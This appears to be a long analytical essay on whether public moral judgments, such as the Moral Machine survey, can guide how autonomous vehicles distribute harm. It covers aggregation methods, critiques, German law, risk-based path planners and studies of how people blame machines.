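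The preferences for the young over the elderly and for people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly favour women and fit people, and have a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The preference for pedestrians over passengers is the same in all the clusters, as is the preference for people crossing legally over people crossing illegally.

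Some differences between countries correlate with culture and institutions, though the paper doesn't claim to have found the causes. People in individualistic countries care more about the number of lives, and people in collectivist ones care less about sparing the young. People in countries with more economic inequality have a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more rule-breaking go unpunished, as Awad and colleagues suggest.

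Most countries' preferences have the same direction but differ in strength. A global rule would therefore agree with most people in nearly every country when two groups differ in only one respect, but it would override some countries' preferences when considerations conflict. Suppose an elderly person has a weight of 1 everywhere, while a child has a weight of 2.8 in one country and 1.4 in another. If the choice is between one child and two elderly people, the first country's weights favor sparing the child and the second's favor sparing the elderly people. A global rule that averaged the two countries' weights would give a child a weight of 2.1 and spare the child in both.

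Averaging over voters also gives each country influence in proportion to its number of respondents on the website, which ranged from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries. Weighting countries equally or by population could produce a different rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each method encodes its own normative priorities, so a designer can't choose between them on technical grounds alone.

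Separate rules for the three clusters wouldn't remove the problem. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) compares the five countries that a consultancy rated as most ready for self-driving cars. The preference for sparing lawful pedestrians is stronger than the world average in the Netherlands and Singapore, and weaker in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Awad and colleagues suggest that a rule against jaywalkers might be welcome in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the other three countries. The prediction of anger is doubtful, because respondents in every country preferred to spare lawful pedestrians.

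### The case for using public judgment

Even if a system combines people's judgments well, letting a machine act on them needs a justification. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that there is no alternative, because philosophers have disagreed about moral principles for centuries and decisions in a car about to crash can't wait until they agree. The researchers propose using society's view as an approximation where there is no agreed principle.

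Another argument is that people have to live with these cars. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2018 that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and refused to use the cars. This argument is about acceptance, which marketing could also secure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a stronger argument about legitimacy. It argues that because people with different beliefs share one society, designers should look for principles that are widely held to be fair rather than try to program in the one true moral theory. But the paper also rejects aligning AI with revealed preferences alone, so it supports asking people which principles they endorse more than it supports averaging the choices they click on.

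Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the hope that a combined judgment may be morally better than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. To see when they would, we can split each person's weight for, say, a homeless man into three parts:

weight = right value + shared bias + personal error.

If the personal errors are independent and average zero, averaging over 1.3 million people reduces their typical effect by a factor of more than 1,000, but it leaves the shared bias unchanged. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022), which summarizes a critique by Hubert Etienne, calls the moral compasses recorded by the survey fickle, contradictory and error-prone. Averaging is a reasonable way to deal with fickleness, but it can't correct a mistake that most people make.

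### The case against

Respondents seem to share some prejudices. They gave homeless people a low priority and criminals an even lower one, and a later experiment confirmed that people protect criminals less than others. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) objects that these categories carry almost no moral information. "Criminal" covers both a person convicted of using marijuana and a neo-Nazi mass shooter, and many homeless people are combat veterans. Jaques also says the survey invites prejudice, since it often gives people no other basis for choosing. Bigman and Gray's results support this, because most people chose equal treatment when they had that option. But a system trained on the forced choices still learns the prejudice.

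Jaques's main objection, that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", would apply even to a survey without these categories. Swerving away from a baby and into an elderly person may seem right in one accident. But if every car followed that rule, Jaques argues, elderly people would lose access to public places, because they would almost certainly be run over in a supermarket parking lot full of darting children. This exaggerates the danger, since the rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone, which should be rare in a parking lot. The objection is stronger for jaywalking. People may accept counting jaywalking against a pedestrian in one dilemma without noticing that, as a policy, this makes a minor offence punishable by death.

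Thinking about policy also brings in options the survey leaves out, such as guardrails, better-placed crosswalks and clear sightlines. For the accidents that remain, Jaques suggests leaving the outcome to chance may be fairer than deciding in advance who will be harmed.

A more general objection is that what people choose doesn't imply anything about what a machine ought to do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers linking the two with the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values, but rejects it because people often behave badly. Trainers could filter out the bad behaviour, but then the machine's norms would come from the trainers' own principles, which the trainers would have to defend. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that more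 data about choices can't establish what ought to happen.

The logic is correct, but it shows only that the argument needs a moral premise. Supporters of public judgment can offer a better one than "machines should copy people", namely that when reasonable people disagree and someone has to decide, those who will bear the consequences should have a fair say. This premise requires a fair procedure even though it doesn't require the public to be right, and polling self-selected volunteers through forced choices on a website is far from fair.

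### The survey authors' replies

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues answer the main criticisms of the survey. One is that ordinary people are too naive to settle such questions. Awad and colleagues reply that policy experts should decide, but should know what citizens think so they can follow public opinion, use it to break a tie, or prepare to explain why they went against it. They also say that the survey's answers are not enough on their own to program a car.

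That concedes much of what Jaques and others want. It also differs from the voting system, in which the combined judgment directly determines what the car does where the law leaves the choice open. The critiques therefore apply more strongly to the voting system than to the survey as a source of information for regulators. Three of the five people who wrote the 2020 reply, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, also worked on the voting system.

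Another criticism is that the dilemmas are too simple. Awad and colleagues reply that simple dilemmas let an experiment isolate one consideration at a time, which a realistic crash would not. This is a good defence of the survey as psychology. The survey is more limited as a guide to programming, because it doesn't show how people would judge cases with several possible manoeuvres and uncertain outcomes.

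Critics also say that such accidents will almost never happen. Awad and colleagues answer that one widely reported crash could do great damage to public trust, and that the same trade-offs arise in ordinary driving. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, so a regulator would have to compare them on other grounds. The example shows that the problem is real, but it also supports Jaques, because people would be judging the pattern of deaths under a policy. Awad and colleagues agree that the survey's data don't solve this version of the problem and call them a starting point for studying it.

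### Letting experts choose the features

In their 2020 paper on learning logical rules, Awad and colleagues propose dividing the work between experts and the public. Experts choose which features a rule may use, the public judges dilemmas built from those features, and a computer learns a rule from the majority's verdicts. Awad and colleagues argue that experts can't do the whole job because they get stuck on the hard trade-offs. Germany's ethics commission, for example, prohibited offsetting victims against one another, then added that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. But leaving everything to the public risks a tyranny of the majority.

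This arrangement deals well with the most obvious prejudices. If experts exclude social status, votes can't make the rule give homeless people less weight. Excluding such features will make the rule predict the survey's answers less accurately, but that isn't a good reason to keep them, because the aim isn't to reproduce the public's prejudices.

Screening also overrides the public less than the survey's averages suggest, because most people seem to want equal treatment on sex, fitness and status. Age is harder because the evidence on what people want is mixed. Age had one of the largest effects in the survey, so if experts exclude it, they decide a major question before the public has a say. Excluding it would also depart further from the answers in Southern countries than from those in Eastern ones.

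The choice of features therefore needs its own justification. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that when researchers restrict the views a system may follow, they report what they restrict, who decided on the restriction, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Awad and colleagues suggest giving citizens a part in the choice, which could help justify it, but they leave the design of that stage to future work.

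Screening can't remove every unfair effect, because a permitted feature can stand in for an excluded one. If poor neighbourhoods have fewer crosswalks, a penalty for crossing illegally will fall mostly on poor people, even though income isn't part of the rule. Screening also doesn't protect a minority that disagrees about the remaining features, since the majority's verdict still decides each dilemma.

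If sex varies in the dilemmas, the learned rule can include needless conditions on it, as it did with the sixteen dilemmas that Awad and colleagues used. Experts who wanted to exclude sex would therefore have to do so before anyone wrote the dilemmas. The public could then judge cases that differ only in permitted features, such as how many people are in danger and whether they are inside the car, and could choose equal treatment as an answer.

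## What learned rules can tell an autonomous vehicle to do

When experts in Germany choose the features for a driving rule, the law already excludes several that influence people's choices in the Moral Machine data but leaves others open.

### Which learned weights are lawful

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), by Germany's Ethics Commission, contains twenty rules for self-driving cars. The commission's fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The rules require a car to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The rules were recommendations, but the government adopted a plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt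 ethical rules for automated driving*.

In 2021 parliament added binding requirements to the road traffic act, which the justice ministry publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). They apply to cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm,
- gives human life the highest priority when the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, and
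- gives people no further weight by personal characteristics when the car can't avoid endangering one life or another.

A regulation from the transport ministry, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), applies these requirements to collision avoidance. As amended in May 2026, it requires the car to detect the people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all of them, and brake or swerve accordingly.

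The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) is an independent expert report, not law. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) explain in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that the Commission's expert group regards dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. The group also wants pedestrians and cyclists to have about as much protection as other road users.

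Here is how the survey's nine factors compare with the German rules:

| Factor | Side that respondents favoured | Position in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | required |
| Age | young over elderly | forbidden |
| Gender | women over men | forbidden |
| Fitness | fit over large | forbidden |
| Social status | higher over lower | forbidden, if status is a personal characteristic |
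| Number | more over fewer | open |
| Law | lawful over unlawful crossing | open |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | open |
| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | open |

Following a learned score can break the law even though people prefer to spare humans over pets. Agrawal and colleagues' combined score gave a cat crossing legally a 69% chance of being spared over a man crossing illegally, so a car that followed it would kill the man. Terms they later added to compare humans with animals correct many such cases. But only 37% of survey respondents spared a criminal crossing on red over a dog. A rule that followed the majority there would break the law in two ways, by putting an animal before a person and by counting the person's criminal record against them.

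Removing the forbidden features also makes a rule much worse at predicting survey responses. In the shorter paper by Agrawal and colleagues, accuracy was 10 points higher with a separate weight for each character than with one weight for all humans and another for all animals. Nearly all of that gain comes from distinctions between people that a car in Germany is not allowed to make.

The commission's position on the number of victims is less clear. It bans offsetting victims against one another, but says that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" and compares it to compulsory vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be in an accident, a program that minimises victims can lower the risk to everybody, including those it later harms. The commission accepts this argument only if the program reduces every road user's risk equally, and it still refuses to let a car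 sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in imminent danger.

This distinction is hard to apply to software, because someone programmed the car's emergency behaviour in advance. The condition of equal benefit is also hard to meet, since a rule that spares the larger group helps people who usually walk in company more than people who usually walk alone. The act doesn't mention numbers, but its aim of reducing harm seems to favour counting people, and the number of people on a side isn't anyone's personal characteristic. A learned weight for number is therefore probably the easiest of the open ones to defend.

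The commission is vague about how to weigh passengers against pedestrians. It says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't, but also that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others. Awad and colleagues quote a later explanation of the rules, under which software may not save the driver unconditionally, but the driver's wellbeing "cannot be put last, either". They find the vagueness understandable, since a clear answer either way would have required some members to defend a position they had opposed.

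The ban on using "personal characteristics" may not cover crossing on red, which is something a person does, so a car might be allowed to count it against a pedestrian. Neither the act nor the commission's rules settle this, or whether a car should prefer to stay on course. The regulation lists both braking and swerving as suitable manoeuvres, but the ban on offsetting victims seems to count against swerving into someone who was not in danger.

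### What manufacturers have to declare

To get a driverless car approved in Germany, a manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the act's requirements. Any manufacturer with this approval has therefore declared that its car does not weight people by personal characteristics. The licensing authority can also demand access to the software and algorithms, so it does not have to rely on the declaration alone.

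These declarations have so far covered few vehicles. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars in significant numbers by May 2026, although some planned to launch robotaxis that year. The European Union approves such cars only in small series of up to 1,500. The act's rule on weighting people doesn't apply to less automated systems in which a driver must be ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for a system of this kind but announced in early 2026 that they would drop it because of high costs and low demand.

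### How a car plans its path

In a Moral Machine dilemma, the car knows exactly who will die. A real car has to predict where other road users will go, and its predictions are uncertain. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built works like this:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists.
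3. It gives each remaining path a cost.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network supplies the probabilities by predicting other road users' movements. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimate from American crash records. It depends on the area of impact, on whether the person is inside a vehicle, and on how abruptly the collision changes the person's speed:

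change in A's speed = *m*B / (*m*A + *m*B) × √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2 *v*A *v*B cos *α*),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second, and the car's by only 0.5. The model leaves out age, gender and quality of life.

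If an acceptable path exists, its cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. Otherwise the planner considers only risk. The cost for risk is

*J*risk = *w*B *J*B + *w*E *J*E + *w*M *J*M − *w*B *J*R.

- *J*B is the average risk to all road users.
- *J*E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises paths that put most of the risk on one person.
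- *J*M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- *J*R is a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger. It multiplies each person's risk by a responsibility score *r*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and adds up the results.

The discount as printed seems to contain an error. *J*B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but *J*R does not. With four road users, the risk to someone with a responsibility score of 0.5 would have a net weight of 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 in these two terms, which would reward the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner must never endanger someone without some benefit, so the discount should presumably also be divided by the number of road users.

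The choice of cost function affects how much risk each person bears. In an invented example, a car has to pass between a cyclist and an empty parked truck. Hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.6, and hitting the truck would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.3.

| Path | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting the truck | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
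|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0060 | 0.0003 | 0.0063 |
| In the middle | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.0012 | 0.0030 | 0.0042 |
| Close to the truck | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.0006 | 0.0090 | 0.0096 |

The planner takes the middle path, which has the lowest total risk and the smallest difference in risk between the two people. The greatest possible harm is 0.6 on every path, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines three simpler cost functions. The "egoistic" one includes only the risk to the car, which here favours passing close to the cyclist. The "altruistic" one includes only the risk that the car poses to others, which favours passing close to the truck. The "collective" one averages the two and favours the middle. On each of these paths, the car avoids a collision at least 96.9% of the time.

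Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Their planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but imposed clearly less on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced higher risks than the car because a crash harms them more.

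The comparison of risks is partly circular, since the researchers measured risk with the same model that their planner uses to minimise it. Simulated accidents, a more independent check, broadly agreed with the comparison, but they were few, and the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the discount for responsibility.

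### Where a learned weight could enter

The most direct way to use a weight from the survey would be to multiply each person's risk by it. In the weights that Agrawal and colleagues published, an elderly man has 0.263 and a man 0.692, so the elderly man counts 0.38 times as much. Suppose the cyclist in the example is an elderly man and the passenger is a younger one:

| Path | Cyclist's weighted risk | Passenger's risk | Weighted total |
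|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.0023 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 |
| In the middle | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0035 |
| Close to the truck | 0.0002 | 0.0090 | 0.0092 |

A planner that minimised this total would now pass close to the cyclist because he is old. It would do this on every such road, usually without anyone noticing. The German act forbids this kind of weighting. Its wording covers endangering lives as well as ending them, although a court might ask whether the danger was unavoidable when the car could have waited behind the cyclist.

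The survey's weight for traffic signals could be used to set the responsibility score, whose size Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research, but the weight is too large to use directly. Crossing on red lowers a side's score by 0.950 when the other side has a green signal, and a man adds only 0.692. A lone man crossing on red would therefore have a responsibility score of 0.950 / 0.692, or about 1.37. The responsibility score must be below 1, because at 1 the planner would ignore his risk, and above 1 it would count his risk as a benefit.

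These problems arise partly because the survey's weights describe choices between certain deaths and don't measure how people weigh risks. The planner needs numbers for how much to value low total risk against equal risk, how much to allow for passengers' time, and the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weight in the simulations, but only as an example. They want road users to agree on the values and propose user studies to find out what people prefer. The methods for learning weights from comparisons could help if people compared ways of distributing risk. Such weights would raise fewer legal problems because they apply to principles rather than kinds of people.

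### A driving policy trained on human preferences

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, instead used human feedback to train a neural network to make crash decisions. The network takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers for details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians on each path. They trained the network on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40.

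Two people with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of simulated responses and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A second network learned from these comparisons to score responses, using the Bradley-Terry model. The driving network then trained for two million steps on a reward that weighted the learned score at 0.7 and fixed safety terms at 0.3.

The network trained with human feedback chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the network directly on a reward they had designed, its accuracy on this measure peaked at 90.3%. By the researchers' account, the network trained with feedback favoured self-sacrifice. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded heroism and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the network learned this preference accurately.

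A failure in training would explain the results at least as well. The network never swerved left, although that was the right action in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have beaten it. Reluctance to act can't explain the pattern, because the network did swerve right. The paper also describes the learned score as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network learned those preferences faithfully. It gives no figures for how often the raters preferred self-sacrifice, which would be the simplest test of the claim.

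The two accuracies may not be comparable either. On 40 scenarios, 36 correct answers give 90.0% and 37 give 92.5%, so the 90.3% peak probably comes from a different measurement. The researchers also successfully trained a version whose right answer was always to stay on course, but they treat this only as a check that the software worked.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters can't represent the public. If a larger group did prefer self-sacrifice, a designer would still have to reconcile that preference with the German commission's view that nobody can be obliged to die for others. With a readable score, anyone could at least have found the problem early by looking up its weight for swerving left.

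### Judging the machine and the people who program it

Using public judgment to program a car assumes that people who say what a car should do would also approve of engineers making it do that. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 American adults in August 2025. In their scenario, a runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each participant judged one of four versions:

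| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

In the last version, participants said whether the engineers should program the robot to divert the train. Support was 13.4 percentage points lower than when the description of the robot left out its programmers (p = 0.001). The difference is about 0.67 in log-odds, somewhat more than the gap of 0.5 between the switch and loop cases in the 42-country survey.

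There is weaker evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human worker. Support was 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman (p = 0.058), and the share who found diverting permissible was 8.2 points lower (p = 0.050). In every version, a majority still approved of saving the four miners.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, much as Jaques does, or they may object to leaving such a decision to a machine. In their written reasons, 12.4% of participants judging the programmed robot mainly said that robots aren't moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those judging the robot without programmers and 5.6% of those judging the engineers. Discomfort with machines therefore seems a poor explanation for the stricter view of the engineers. However, a language model sorted these answers, and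 Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory.

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 195 students to rate a railway worker or an AI program that had either thrown the switch or left it alone. Students blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 against 31.6 on a 100-point scale), whichever choice it had made, but did not rate its behaviour as less permissible. In the footbridge case, a second group of 194 students rated pushing as much less moral than doing nothing (37.5 against 63.8), and their ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI agents.

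This and the equal figures for the repairman and the robot suggest that people apply roughly the same rules to humans and machines but blame machines more in the switch case. According to Chen and Xie, people in thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues also expected similar conduct from humans and robots, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. A rule that predicts what people want a car to do may therefore be a poor predictor of how much they will blame it after a crash.

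People also judge a car's decision by whether they would have made it themselves. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) had 34 people answer Moral Machine dilemmas and then showed them what an AI had supposedly decided. Participants found the decision far more acceptable when it matched their own. No single rule can match everyone's answers, so even a rule that perfectly summarized public opinion would seem wrong to many people in the cases where they disagree.

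### Whether trolley dilemmas matter for driving

Some of these difficulties might not matter if cars never faced such dilemmas. In 2017, the Ethics Commission wanted engineers to prevent them through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, and limits on where cars may operate. It noted that no car had all the information needed to reliably assess an accident's effects and compare kinds of harm. It also thought that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer in advance.

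This is a strong case against storing a ranking of victims in a car. A planner that can't tell whether a pedestrian is a doctor can't use a weight assigned to doctors, and a car that slows down in time does not have to choose a victim. But cars still can't avoid distributing harm. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities already do so when they set speed limits and safe distances, accepting some danger in return for faster traffic. A car could not drive without some risk, and a planner passing between a cyclist and a truck has to divide that risk somehow, even if its designer ignores the question.

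The reply shows that the ethical problem is real, but not that trolley data can solve it. Ho and Griffiths suggest that making the features behind people's Moral Machine choices explicit is likely to help in deciding how to design and regulate autonomous vehicles. This is plausible for regulation, because the learned rules show officials where a ban, such as the one on considering age, departs from respondents' preferences. The data are less useful for design, because designers don't need a survey to handle features whose legal status is clear, and for the unsettled features they need numbers that the survey can't supply.

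The most common trade-off in driving is between safety and time. Driving more slowly past a school delays the passengers by a few seconds but makes a crash less likely and less harmful to everyone nearby. A survey could measure how many seconds people would give up for this added safety, though the Moral Machine could not, because the brakes have already failed in all of its dilemmas.
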